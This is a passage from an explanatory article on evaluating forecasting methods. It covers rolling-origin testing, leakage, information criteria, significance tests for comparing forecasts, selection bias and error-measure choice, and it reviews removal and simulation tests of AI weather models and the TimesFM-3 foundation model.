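2. Fit both methods to months 1 to 56, forecast month 57 and record both errors.
3. Add month 57 to the training data, refit both methods and forecast month 58.
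4. Continue up to the forecast for month 96, which makes 40 origins.
5. Scale the errors and average them for each method.

The 24 months follow a rule of thumb in SAS's *Rob Hyndman on time series cross validation* (2016), which is to hold out about the latest 20% of the history. The forecasts should also reach as far ahead as the decision requires. A firm that can't change its supply for the next two weeks needs accurate forecasts for the third week, so it should record the three-week-ahead error from each origin.

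In this procedure the training data grow with each step, which suits short series. If old data no longer apply, the owner could instead use a rolling window, fitting every model to only the latest 56 months at each step. Refitting a large network at every origin may take too much computation, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* notes that machine-learning practitioners often refit only occasionally and feed new data into the existing model in between. The test should use the same routine the owner will use in practice.

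Charts are a poor substitute for accuracy scores. On a chart, a naive forecast from a rolling origin traces the same line as the actual values, one month late. It looks impressive because readers notice the small horizontal distance between the lines, but the forecast error is the vertical distance.

### How later data leak into training

Outside forecasting, researchers usually estimate out-of-sample error by cross-validation. They shuffle the observations, divide them into perhaps ten groups, and predict each group with a model fitted to the other nine. This uses every observation for both fitting and testing. But with a time series, the model that predicts month 60 may have months 59 and 61 in its training data.

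Filling a gap in a series is easier than forecasting its next value. In a random walk whose monthly changes have variance s², the best forecast of month 60 from the past is month 59's value, with an expected squared error of s². If month 61 is also known, the average of months 59 and 61 has an expected squared error of s²/2. A flexible model that learns to use both neighbouring months will therefore have an expected squared error in testing that is half the lowest it could achieve in real forecasting.

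*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* reports that ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles the data, is valid if a model forecasts only from a fixed number of past values, the series keeps the same statistical properties throughout, and the model's errors are not correlated over time. It recommends the method for short series, where the first forecast origins would have very little training data. If the errors are correlated, the model has missed a pattern and cross-validation will underestimate its error.

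Leaks can also occur when researchers prepare the data. A network typically learns from windows, such as seven days of temperatures followed by the value to predict. If researchers cut the series into windows before splitting it, windows in the training and test sets can share days. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect on 1,462 days of temperature data. With tenfold cross-validation, cutting the windows first lowered the root mean squared error by as much as 20.5%, from 2.89 to 2.30. With a single split in date order, the effect was usually below 5%.

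It isn't clear that shared days caused all of the 20.5%. The test blocks were about 146 consecutive days long and the windows were at most ten days long, so only windows near the edges of a block could overlap with the training data. In tenfold cross-validation, the model also trains on days after the test block, however the windows are cut, so even the "clean" version wasn't a true forecasting test.

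Information can leak in other ways even with a rolling origin. Smoothing or normalising the whole series before the split carries information from the test period into the training data. A model that forecasts tomorrow's sales from today's totals can't run until midnight, so staff who need the forecast by five can't use it. When one model learns from many series with different dates, the training data from one series may include a crash that falls in another's test period. A time-series foundation model may also have been pre-trained on the test data, which is called contamination.

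### Adding a penalty to the in-sample error

Rolling origins need a long record. Information criteria let the forecaster fit the model to all the data, and they estimate its performance by adding a penalty to the in-sample fit. Cavanaugh and Neath (2019) trace the first widely accepted one to Hirotugu Akaike in 1973. The Akaike information criterion is

AIC = −2 log L + 2k

where L is the likelihood, the probability or probability density that the fitted model gives to the observed data, k is the number of estimated parameters, including the noise variance, and log is the natural logarithm. Lower is better. For a regression with normal noise, −2 log L is n × log(in-sample MSE) plus a constant that is the same for every model.

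The penalty corresponds to the gap between in-sample and out-of-sample error. When the in-sample MSE is close to the noise variance σ², ranking models by AIC is nearly the same as ranking them by

in-sample MSE + 2σ²k/n

which adds the earlier formula's gap to each model's error. (Counting the noise variance in k adds the same amount to every model.)

AIC relies on a large sample and penalises too little in a small one. The corrected version is

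AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

and the extra term vanishes as n grows. The Bayesian information criterion has a penalty that rises with the sample size:

BIC = −2 log L + k log n

The next table compares two regressions on 48 months of data. The larger one has three more coefficients and fits 14% better. The constant is left out.

| | 3 coefficients (k = 4) | 6 coefficients (k = 7) |
|---|---|---|
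| In-sample MSE | 100 | 86 |
| AIC | 229.0 | 227.8 |
| AICc | 230.0 | 230.6 |
| BIC | 236.5 | 240.9 |

The larger model scores better on AIC, and the smaller one scores better on the other two. AIC and BIC can disagree even in large samples because they were designed for different purposes. Teaching notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university, describe AIC as a way to find the model that would best predict new data from exactly the same conditions, and BIC as a way to find the model most likely to be true.

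As shown earlier, adding a single predictor with variance 1 improves the forecasts if β² > σ²/n. The squared estimate of β is too high by σ²/n on average, so it makes sense to require it to exceed 2σ²/n, which is approximately AIC's rule. BIC instead requires it to exceed σ² log(n)/n, or 3.9σ²/n with 48 observations.

If the predictor is useless, AIC still includes it about 16% of the time, however many observations there are. BIC includes it about 5% of the time with 48 observations and 0.9% with 1,000. But if the true β² is 3σ²/n, which is large enough that including the predictor helps, AIC includes it in about 63% of samples and BIC (with 48 observations) in 41%. A forecaster who expects many small real effects should therefore prefer AIC or AICc, while BIC is safer when most of the candidates are probably useless.

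These criteria can be used in fewer cases than rolling origins. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* explains that AIC can't compare exponential smoothing with ARIMA, because software computes their likelihoods differently. It also can't compare a model of the sales levels with a model of their monthly changes. For time series, AIC approximates the squared error one step ahead, which may not be the horizon that matters. Because AIC relies on a parameter count, it can't be used for most neural networks.

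Minimum description length treats model choice as data compression. It selects the model that gives the shortest combined description of the model and of the data encoded with its help. A more complex model takes longer to describe but shortens the description of the data. In the simplest version, each parameter adds ½ log₂ n bits, or about 2.8 bits for 48 observations. This length grows with n because more data justify stating the parameter's value more precisely. The total length is then proportional to BIC and selects the same model. Other versions encode the parameters differently and can select a different model.

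### Comparing two methods on the same dates

To judge the gap of 0.02 between smoothing and the network, the owner should subtract one method's scaled error from the other's at each of the 40 origins. A month with an unexpected bulk order is hard for both methods, and the subtraction removes most of what they have in common. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 0.16. The standard error of their average is

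0.16/√40 ≈ 0.025

if the differences are independent. The standard error is a measure of how much the average gap would vary from one set of 40 origins to another. If each method's own errors had a standard deviation of 0.6, treating the two lists as unrelated would give a standard error of about 0.13, five times as large.

The gap is less than one standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.03 to 0.07, so the network could be clearly better than smoothing or somewhat worse. With 400 independent origins, which would take more than 33 years to collect at one a month, the same gap would have a standard error of 0.008 and an interval from about 0.004 to 0.036. That would be good evidence that the network is better.

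Testing on many series is quicker. Ebrahim and colleagues tested methods on 1,000 monthly series from a forecasting competition, with up to three forecast origins per series. Forecasts from neighbouring origins overlapped, so the researchers averaged the errors within each series and compared methods across series. This avoids counting overlapping forecasts as separate evidence, although series that respond to the same economic shocks are still not fully independent.

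### Overlapping forecasts

Overlap matters whenever forecasts reach more than one step ahead. Suppose the owner forecasts sales three months ahead at the end of January, February and March. The forecasts are for April, May and June, so a lasting jump in sales during April affects all three. If such jumps hurt the network's accuracy more than smoothing's, a single event will make the network less accurate in all three comparisons.

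If the differences between the methods have a correlation of 2/3 between origins one month apart and 1/3 between origins two months apart, the standard error for 40 origins rises from 0.025 to about 0.044, as if there were only 13 independent origins. For forecasts 12 months ahead, with correlations that fade in the same way over 11 months, the 40 origins would be equivalent to fewer than four independent ones.

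The Diebold–Mariano test allows for this. Let dₜ be the difference between the two methods' losses (squared or absolute errors, for example) at origin t, and h the number of steps ahead. The statistic is

DM = average of dₜ ÷ √{[γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)]/n}

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is their covariance with the differences k origins earlier. The sum stops at h − 1 because the errors of the best possible h-step forecasts are uncorrelated beyond that point. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) also applies a standard small-sample correction, which multiplies DM by √[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n] and compares the result with a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For the lamp shop's three-month forecasts, a gap of 0.02 gives a DM of 0.46, or 0.43 after the correction. It would have to exceed about 2.02 to be significant at the 5% level.

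The test works badly when there are few forecasts and a long horizon. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse found in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (2017) that the estimate under the square root is frequently negative in such cases. If γ₀ is 1 and the estimates of γ₁ and γ₂ are −0.4 and −0.2, the sum γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂) is −0.2 and the statistic can't be computed. Some versions avoid this by giving the more distant covariances less weight. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) has only 36 to 42 forecasts per horizon and repeats its tests with several versions, because the choice can matter.

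A simple baseline can miss in the same direction for a long time, so the differences in accuracy between it and another forecast can be strongly correlated over time. This happened when Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, compared a simple autoregressive forecast of euro-area inflation with two baselines, a rolling average and a constant forecast of 2%, the inflation target. The differences were not statistically significant even at short horizons, where the baselines were less accurate.

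A good forecast's gain may therefore be less likely to reach statistical significance against a poor baseline than against a competitor nearly as good. Coroneo and Iacone also show that when the correlation is strong enough, the test starts to show differences between equally accurate forecasts. They suggest checking how persistent the differences are before trusting the result.

### The lucky winner

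So far the owner has compared one network with smoothing, but in practice the owner may have tried 20, with different numbers of layers or input months, and reported the best. Suppose all 20 are equally accurate and their scores are independent, normally distributed and have the same standard error. The best score will then overstate that network's accuracy by about 1.87 standard errors on average. With a standard error of 0.025, that is 0.047, more than twice the 0.02 gap that the owner hoped was real. The average overstatement is 1.16 standard errors for the best of five networks and 2.51 for the best of 100.

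Networks fitted to the same data tend to make similar errors, which reduces the bias. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.75, the bias is half as large as it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. The owner should also count abandoned settings, since each was another chance to score well by luck.

Significance tests have the same problem. If 20 networks are exactly as good as smoothing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one network will look significantly better at the usual 5% level is about 40%. The simple Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Petropoulos and colleagues describe another approach, White's "reality check", which tests all the methods together to guard against choosing one that looks better only because many were tried.

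Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, propose reporting every method that could plausibly be the best. Their procedure tests whether all the candidates are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the procedure drops the worst performer and tests the rest again, until the test no longer rejects equality. The remaining methods form the set. In large samples, a 95% set contains the best method, or all of them if several tie, at least 95% of the time. To allow for overlapping forecasts, the procedure can estimate the uncertainty by resampling blocks of consecutive dates, which keeps most of the correlation between neighbouring dates.

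The set is large when the data can't separate good methods from bad ones. Hansen and colleagues computed it for a well-known group of US inflation forecasts. In an earlier period, when inflation was volatile, relatively few models remained in the set. The later period, when inflation was smooth, provided much less information.

Their results also explained why two earlier studies had disagreed about whether any model could beat a no-change forecast. One study's no-change forecast repeated the last month's inflation rate and was never included in the set. The other study's repeated the rate over the past year and had the lowest squared error in the later period. Whether a model beats the baseline therefore depends on which baseline the forecaster picked.

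The lamp shop can use a more direct remedy, which is to test on the 24 months it set aside. After choosing a network on the 40 origins, the owner can compare it with smoothing on those 24 months, still forecasting one month at a time. Any luck the network had in the earlier months doesn't carry over, so the new estimate of the gap is free of selection bias, but it is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.033. If the owner dislikes the result and adjusts the network, the 24 months become part of the selection and no longer provide a clean test.

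The effect of selecting the best method is easy to check when a researcher can simulate more data. Ebrahim and colleagues compared each method with the best one in each of 36 simulated scenarios. This could have exaggerated the shortfall, because the best method might have been lucky. TimesFM-3's largest ratio to the best method was 1.31. When the researchers picked the best method on half of the series and measured the ratio on the other half, it was 1.32, so with 200 series per scenario, luck had hardly affected the figure.

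A business with thousands of products faces this problem repeatedly if it chooses a separate forecasting method for each product from a short record. Fildes and Petropoulos (2015), in *Simple versus complex selection rules for forecasting many time series*, compared this approach with using one method for everything. Individual selection worked best within groups of similar series, such as those with a trend, and when the methods' relative performance was stable over time. If the method that was most accurate for a product last year often does worse than the others this year, the business is mostly selecting on noise.

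### When a test finds no difference

The 40 origins also don't show that smoothing and the network are equally accurate. If the network's true advantage were 0.02, a test with a standard error of 0.025 would detect it only about 12% of the time. Ebrahim and colleagues make the same point about TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA. Even with 200 series per scenario, their comparison was unlikely to detect differences smaller than about 6%, so the lack of a clear winner "does not show that the two methods are equivalent".

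To argue that two methods are equally good in practice, the owner needs to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter. If that is 0.02, the whole confidence interval for the difference should lie between −0.02 and 0.02. An interval that narrow would take about 250 independent origins, even if the measured difference were exactly zero. The one-standard-error rule, which picks the simplest method within one standard error of the best, is a much looser condition and doesn't establish that the methods are equally good.

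### When the error measure decides the winner

More data won't settle which method is better if the answer depends on the error measure. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated a slow-moving product with no sales in about 70% of periods. Forecasting zero did best on absolute error, while forecasting the average did best on squared error. Thousands more periods of the same kind would only make both results more certain.

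The choice can even reverse the apparent strengths of a single model. On the same product, TimesFM-3's usual forecast, the middle one of its nine quantiles, had a MASE 22–26% lower than the best general-purpose classical method's, but it lost to the classical methods on squared error. The researchers then took the average of the nine quantiles as the forecast instead:

| Forecast taken from TimesFM-3 | MASE | Squared-error version |
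|---|---|---|
| Middle quantile | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.81 |
| Average of the nine quantiles | 0.92–1.00 | 0.69–0.76 |

The ranges cover four lengths of series. With the average, TimesFM-3 lost its lead on MASE and scored about the same as AutoARIMA on both measures. Its low MASE had come from forecasts close to zero.

The conclusion can also depend on how a researcher combines results across series. On the same simulated product, TimesFM-3 had a slightly higher error than seasonal naive on 65–72% of the series but a lower average error, because seasonal naive failed badly on a minority. TimesFM-3 was better in a test based on averages, but a test based on ranks showed no difference. A shop that can absorb small errors but not large ones should give more weight to the test based on averages.

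Changing the error measure can change which method ranks first in a benchmark table. *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) includes an illustrative table of three recent methods for long-range forecasting. On one dataset, the first method has the lowest squared error at all four horizons, while the second has the lowest absolute error at all four. At the shortest horizon, their squared errors are 0.311 and 0.312. The table has no standard errors, so a reader can't tell whether the gap of 0.001 reflects a real difference in accuracy.

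The measures don't always conflict. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* cites research in which many measures agreed on the most consistently dominant methods when the sample was large. For series that are mostly zeros, it recommends squared errors. The owner should choose a measure that reflects what errors cost the shop, and choose it before seeing the scores, because if the owner tries several and reports the one that most favors the network, the network's lead may be luck.

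## Testing robustness with altered and simulated data

A test on held-out history covers only the conditions that occurred on the test dates. If a rival shop opens nearby in about 2% of years, a ten-year test has an 18% chance of including even one such year, and a single case would be weak evidence of which method forecasts best in such years. The lamp shop's 40 forecast origins can show how a method performs in ordinary trading, but not how it would perform after an event missing from the record.

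In a modified-data test, forecasters alter, resample or simulate the training or test data to see how a model behaves. Nagel did this with artificial returns that tended to reverse, and researchers studying climate emulators did it with extra climate simulations.

### Five modified-data tests

| Test | What the tester does | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes certain conditions from the training data and then tests the model on them | Whether the model can forecast conditions unlike any in its training data |
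| Disturbance | Adds noise, gaps, outliers or level shifts to the inputs | How far bad data spoil the forecasts, and how quickly the forecasts adapt to a real change |
| Block resampling | Rebuilds the record from randomly chosen runs of consecutive dates | How much a result depends on the particular dates in the record |
| Planting or reversing a pattern | Adds a known pattern to the data, or turns an existing one around | Whether the forecasts respond to patterns in the data |
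| Simulation | Generates whole series from a known rule | How close each method comes to the best possible forecast, and where it breaks down |

Removing selected observations from the training data and testing the model on them comes closest to a real surprise, because the test conditions actually occurred. The test needs a control because deleting data also leaves the model with less to learn from. The control is a second model, trained after deleting the same number of observations at random. Both models must be trained from scratch, so a finished model alone is not enough to run the test.

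A method that is little affected by outliers tends to react slowly to level shifts. Suppose monthly lamp sales have been steady at 100 and the latest figure is 160. If the 160 is a typing error, the naive forecast for next month is 60 too high, exponential smoothing with α = 0.3 is 18 too high, and the average of the last 40 months is only 1.5 too high. If sales really have moved to 160, the naive forecast is right, smoothing is 42 too low and the average is 58.5 too low. The owner therefore has to decide whether outliers or level shifts are more common. In either test, the owner should disturb only the inputs and leave the later values used for scoring unchanged, because otherwise the scores partly measure the disturbance itself.

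Resampling uses blocks of consecutive months because shuffling single months would destroy the dependence between neighbours, on which most forecasts rely. If successive months have a correlation of 0.7, shuffling reduces it to about zero. A series rebuilt from 12-month blocks keeps 11 of every 12 neighbouring pairs, so the correlation falls only to about 0.64. Longer blocks keep more of the dependence, but a short record contains few of them.

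Testers can resample a model's errors in the same way. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared AI weather models with the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, a set of forecasts that represents the range of possible weather. The test was to forecast, three days ahead, whether a local heat record would be broken. One AI model, WeatherNext 2, scored 24% better than the ensemble, and block resampling gave a 90% interval of 23% to 26%. But every block came from 2022, so the interval doesn't reflect how much the improvement might vary from year to year.

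The owner could plant a pattern by adding 10 lamps to every March in the record, then refit each method and note how far its forecast for next March rises. The seasonal naive forecast rises by the full 10. The historical average, if it covers whole years, rises by 10/12, or about 0.8. Both versions of the record contain the original noise, so it largely cancels out when the forecasts are compared.

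*Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) applied a similar idea to the storm that struck California's Oroville Dam area in 2017. The researchers made "future" and "past" versions of the storm and used a physics-based model's response to them as the reference. In the more extreme "future" test, the forecasts of two AI models, AFNO and especially SFNO, lost almost all of the difference between the altered and real storms within 24 hours, in effect returning to the storm that really happened.

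A simulation starts from a data-generating process, the rule that produces the observations. The tester knows this rule for simulated sales, unlike for real ones, and can therefore calculate the lowest achievable error. If each month's distance from the average is 0.7 times the previous month's plus noise with a standard deviation of 2, no method can have an expected squared error below 4 one month ahead. A method that scores 4.4 is 10% above the minimum.

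### Fixing the pass criterion in advance

A tester who sees the results first can usually find some criterion that a favourite model meets. The lamp shop's owner could avoid this by working in the following order:

1. Write down the change to test for, its size and the decision that depends on it. An example is a 20% drop in sales, which would affect next month's order.
2. List the methods, including a baseline, and choose the error measure.
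3. Set the pass criterion. The owner might require the network's average error to be no higher than smoothing's on unaltered data, and at most 1.2 times the best method's on altered data.
4. Decide how many altered series to make and what control to include.
5. Give a dated copy of the plan to someone else.
6. Score every method on the unaltered data and then on the altered data, refitting each one as the shop would in practice.
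7. Report every scenario, and label any analysis added later as exploratory.

If the network fails and the owner changes it, the next test needs new altered series.

With 200 series per scenario, Ebrahim and colleagues could detect differences of about 6% between TimesFM-3 and AutoARIMA. They would have needed 800 series per scenario to detect differences half that size.

The same study shows why the criterion should be part of the plan. Ebrahim and colleagues fixed their processes, methods, error measures and five hypotheses 22 minutes before the computer saved its first forecasts. None of the hypotheses was fully supported. For example, they had expected a combination of classical methods to beat each of its members, but one member, AutoARIMA, did better on its own. But their plan had no rule for deciding whether a hypothesis had passed, so they had to judge that afterwards. They also chose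 their main summary, the worst case across scenarios, after writing the plan.

### FourCastNet without strong cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the world's weather six hours ahead and uses each forecast as the input for the next. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. To create some, the researchers removed strong tropical cyclones from the network's training data and then tested it on even stronger ones.

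The data came from ERA5, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. A cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower. The researchers prepared five training sets from the years 1979–2015:

| Training set | Samples removed |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| No strong cyclones | All with a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, about a quarter of the data |
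| Random removal | As many as in the set above, with the same seasonal balance, but none containing a strong cyclone |
| No strong western Pacific cyclones | Those below 988 hPa in the tropical western Pacific |
| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | Those below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic |

The 988 hPa threshold corresponds roughly to Category 3, so the second set contained only Category 1 and 2 cyclones. The researchers also removed the two samples before each strong cyclone, because part of the training uses the next two steps as targets and would otherwise have included the cyclone.

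They trained five models on each set, each starting from different random weights. Each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four graphics processors, for a total of about 700 processor-days.

The researchers tested the models on 20 cyclones from 2018–2023 that reached Category 5, which they defined as a pressure below 970 hPa in ERA5 for at least 12 hours. They ran each of the five models from 51 slightly different starting conditions per storm, which made 5,100 forecasts for a training set.

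The models trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate on ordinary weather as the full and random-removal models, both in the tropics and worldwide. They also did about as well on weak cyclones, and forecast the paths of the strongest ones about as well as the full models. A forecaster who relied on the usual scores would not have noticed a problem.

The models trained without strong cyclones forecast the intensity of the strongest storms badly. The full and random-removal models followed the strengthening of the 20 storms fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The models without strong cyclones had some skill on the first day. After that, their forecast strengthening slowed sharply near the 988 hPa threshold, and the typical pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When the researchers started the forecasts a day after a storm had crossed the threshold, these models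 forecast that it would weaken.

In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Nearly all forecasts from the full and random-removal models had Lee reaching Category 5, but about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, and none had its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days.

The random-removal models show that the smaller training set didn't cause the failure. The failure also wasn't due to a lack of low-pressure examples, since the training data included many storms outside the tropics with pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their low pressure often comes with light winds. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat of condensing water vapour, and their low pressure comes with strong winds.

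Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean did less harm. The models trained without strong western Pacific cyclones forecast that all 13 test storms there would strengthen, and they did about as well as the full models on three. The North Atlantic test gave a similar result. Those models could still learn from many strong cyclones elsewhere, since the western Pacific accounted for about 51% of the samples removed from the second set and the North Atlantic for only 9%. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues later reported in SIAM News that other AI weather models could likewise forecast extreme rainfall events that were new to one region but common in others.

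The full FourCastNet models forecast Category 5 cyclones fairly well, so the experiment shows a weakness only for cyclones stronger than any in the training data. It also covers only one model, from 2022, and one type of extreme weather. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way, but that needs testing.

### Newer weather models

Retraining is expensive, so researchers have mostly tested newer global models as released, on weather that broke local records. The results depend heavily on the scoring method. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier study of three AI models that each issue a single forecast. These models underestimated how often records fell and by how much, compared with the European Centre's single high-resolution forecast. The study concluded that AI models have a structural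 difficulty with unprecedented weather.

Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that even a perfect forecast could produce this result. A model trained to minimise squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is normally distributed around 30°C with a standard deviation of 3°C, the best forecast is 30°C. When the temperature passes 33°C, it averages about 34.6°C, so anyone who checks only those days will find the forecast about 4.6°C too low on average.

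A single run of a physics-based model is one possible outcome, so it reaches extreme values more often than an AI forecast does. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that physics-based models typically score better when researchers count only the extremes that occurred, while AI models generally score better when false alarms count for more than misses. The models contained similar amounts of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated all the forecasts in the same way before comparing them and found that the AI models were the most informative about extremes in most settings.

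Newer AI models avoid the problem by forecasting a range of possible outcomes. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared forecasts from four of them with the European Centre's ensemble forecasts for land areas in 2022. The AI models scored better on record heat and cold at almost every horizon from two to ten days, even for temperatures far beyond the old record. For wind, their advantage shrank as the records became more extreme.

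Wessel and colleagues found that 39–45% of heat records were above every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for the AI model WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction cut the ensemble's share to 9–16%. The corrected ensemble still scored worse overall on records than WeatherNext 2, partly because it now forecast too many of them.

The two studies got different results for the uncorrected ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast too many of the most extreme ones. This may be because they used different reconstructions of the weather as the truth. In a separate check on single forecasts for 2020, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that changing only the reconstruction could reverse the ranking of the models.

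*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 peer-reviewed papers and concludes that physics-based models still do better than data-driven ones on record-breaking events. But the evidence on such events is limited, and the objection about single forecasts applies to much of it.

The good results on heat don't contradict the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks the July record in one place may be common in another, so forecasting it resembles the easier test, in which FourCastNet was trained without the strong cyclones from one ocean. Only a removal test can guarantee that the training data contain nothing similar.

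Newer models still make tropical cyclones too weak. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three of them on 178 cyclones. The best one, FGN, located the storm more accurately than the European Centre's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, but it underestimated peak winds. The models had strong cyclones in their training data, so the study didn't test how they would handle storms stronger than any in the record.

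A later removal test gave a more hopeful result, though on an easier task. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, a model that takes the first hours of a rainstorm in southeast Texas and generates possible continuations. They trained it without the 96 most extreme stretches of storm data, including Hurricane Harvey, and fixed the exclusion rule before generating anything. StormGen produced 32 continuations for each excluded stretch. For a typical excluded storm, about 34% of the continuations were within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and peak intensity. This share didn't decline steadily as the storms became more severe.

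However, the researchers had instructed StormGen to generate extreme storms, whereas FourCastNet had to predict without such an instruction that a storm would become extreme. StormGen's result is therefore useful for planning flood defences, but it doesn't show that a forecasting model can warn of an unprecedented storm.

Researchers can also make new test storms from real ones. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, slightly altered the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, and its pressure fell to more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. A weather model calculated what happened to the altered storm, so testing another model on it measures agreement between the two models.

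### TimesFM-3 on nine known processes

Ebrahim and colleagues used simulated data to avoid testing models on series they had been trained on. They cite a count of 401 datasets used to test 22 time-series foundation models. Only about 6% of those datasets had never been part of any model's training data. A newly simulated series can't have been in that training data.

They generated series from nine processes:

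| Process | Behaviour | Classical method that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | Returns gradually to its average | ARIMA |
| Autoregression with a moving average | The same, with an added effect of the latest shock | ARIMA |
| ARIMA with drift | Wanders, with an upward tendency | ARIMA |
| Seasonal ARIMA | Has a yearly pattern that changes over time | ARIMA |
| Exponential smoothing | Has a slowly changing level, trend and yearly pattern | Exponential smoothing |
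| Level break | Jumps to a new level partway through the history | None |
| Logistic growth | Rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off | None |
| Intermittent demand | Is zero about 70% of the time | None |
| Changing volatility | Returns to its average, with calm and turbulent spells | ARIMA, for the average only |

Each process produced 200 series at each of four lengths: 24, 48, 96 and 200 observations. That makes 36 scenarios and 7,200 series. The methods forecast the next 12 values. For the classical methods, the researchers specified which series had a 12-month pattern, while they gave TimesFM-3 only the past values.

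To compare methods across scenarios, the researchers divided each method's average MASE by the lowest average MASE in the same scenario. For seasonal ARIMA series with 200 observations, TimesFM-3 scored 1.161 and AutoARIMA, the best method, scored 0.886, so TimesFM-3's ratio was 1.31, its highest in any of the 36 scenarios.

| Method | Median ratio | Average ratio | Worst ratio | Where the worst ratio occurred |
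|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.31 | Seasonal ARIMA, 200 observations |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 1.14 | 2.22 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 observations |
| Combination of three classical methods | 1.11 | 1.27 | 3.00 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 observations |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 1.37 | 3.50 | Seasonal ARIMA, 24 observations |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 1.47 | 5.65 | Logistic growth, 48 observations |
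| Theta | 1.25 | 1.61 | 4.69 | Seasonal ARIMA, 200 observations |

(Theta extrapolates a trend after removing a fixed seasonal pattern. The combination averages the forecasts of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA.)

TimesFM-3 was rarely far behind the best method, but other methods sometimes beat it. On seasonal ARIMA series with at least four yearly cycles, AutoARIMA's error was 21–24% lower than TimesFM-3's, and even seasonal naive did better. Four other foundation models that the researchers tested had worst ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, so TimesFM-3's small worst ratio isn't a general property of foundation models.

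The classical methods failed most clearly when they had only two yearly cycles of data. On series generated by exponential smoothing, AutoETS had a MASE of 3.03 with 24 observations, compared with 1.14 for seasonal naive and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. AutoETS searched a family of models that contained the true one, but it chose a non-seasonal model for all 200 series.

This was underfitting, and the rule from the section on fitting noise explains why it increased the error so much. The yearly pattern began with a variance of about 50, while the noise had a variance of 4. Ignoring the pattern therefore added far more error than seasonal naive does by copying last year's noise along with the pattern. In Kolassa's simulation, leaving out a seasonal pattern helped because the pattern was weak compared with the noise.

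Simulation also let the researchers separate the error from choosing a model from the error from estimating it. They gave one version of ARIMA the true number of terms, so that it only had to estimate the weights. On the simple autoregression with 24 observations, its MASE was 1.351, against 1.417 for TimesFM-3 and 1.485 for AutoARIMA. AutoARIMA did worse than TimesFM-3 there because it had to select the model.

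A software fault made AutoETS look weak on seasonal ARIMA series with 96 observations. Its MASE was 2.41 in the Python package used for the study and 1.04 in a standard R package, because the Python version had set the seasonal smoothing parameter to a poor value. Running a second implementation is therefore a useful check before blaming a method for a bad result.

### Level breaks, longer horizons and random parameters

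The level-break series jumped by ten times the noise's standard deviation 70% of the way through the history. They tested whether methods adapt to a break that had already happened, since none could have predicted one in the forecast period. TimesFM-3's error ranged from 5% lower to 5% higher than AutoETS's, depending on the length.

The prediction intervals differed much more. An 80% interval should contain 80% of the later values. The classical methods' intervals contained 97% to almost 100% of them, because the jump had inflated their estimates of the noise. TimesFM-3's intervals contained 83–89% and were about half as wide. A shop that used the classical intervals to set its safety stock would hold far more than it needed.

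TimesFM-3 lost its worst-case advantage at long horizons. The researchers regenerated the series with 48 later values. For steps 25 to 48, excluding logistic growth, AutoARIMA's worst ratio was 1.41 and TimesFM-3's was 1.80.

After 200 observations, the logistic growth series had levelled off near 200, but TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 by step 48, and those of two other foundation models fell to 98 and 146. TimesFM-3's MASE over the 48 steps was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value. The researchers couldn't establish what in the model caused the decline.

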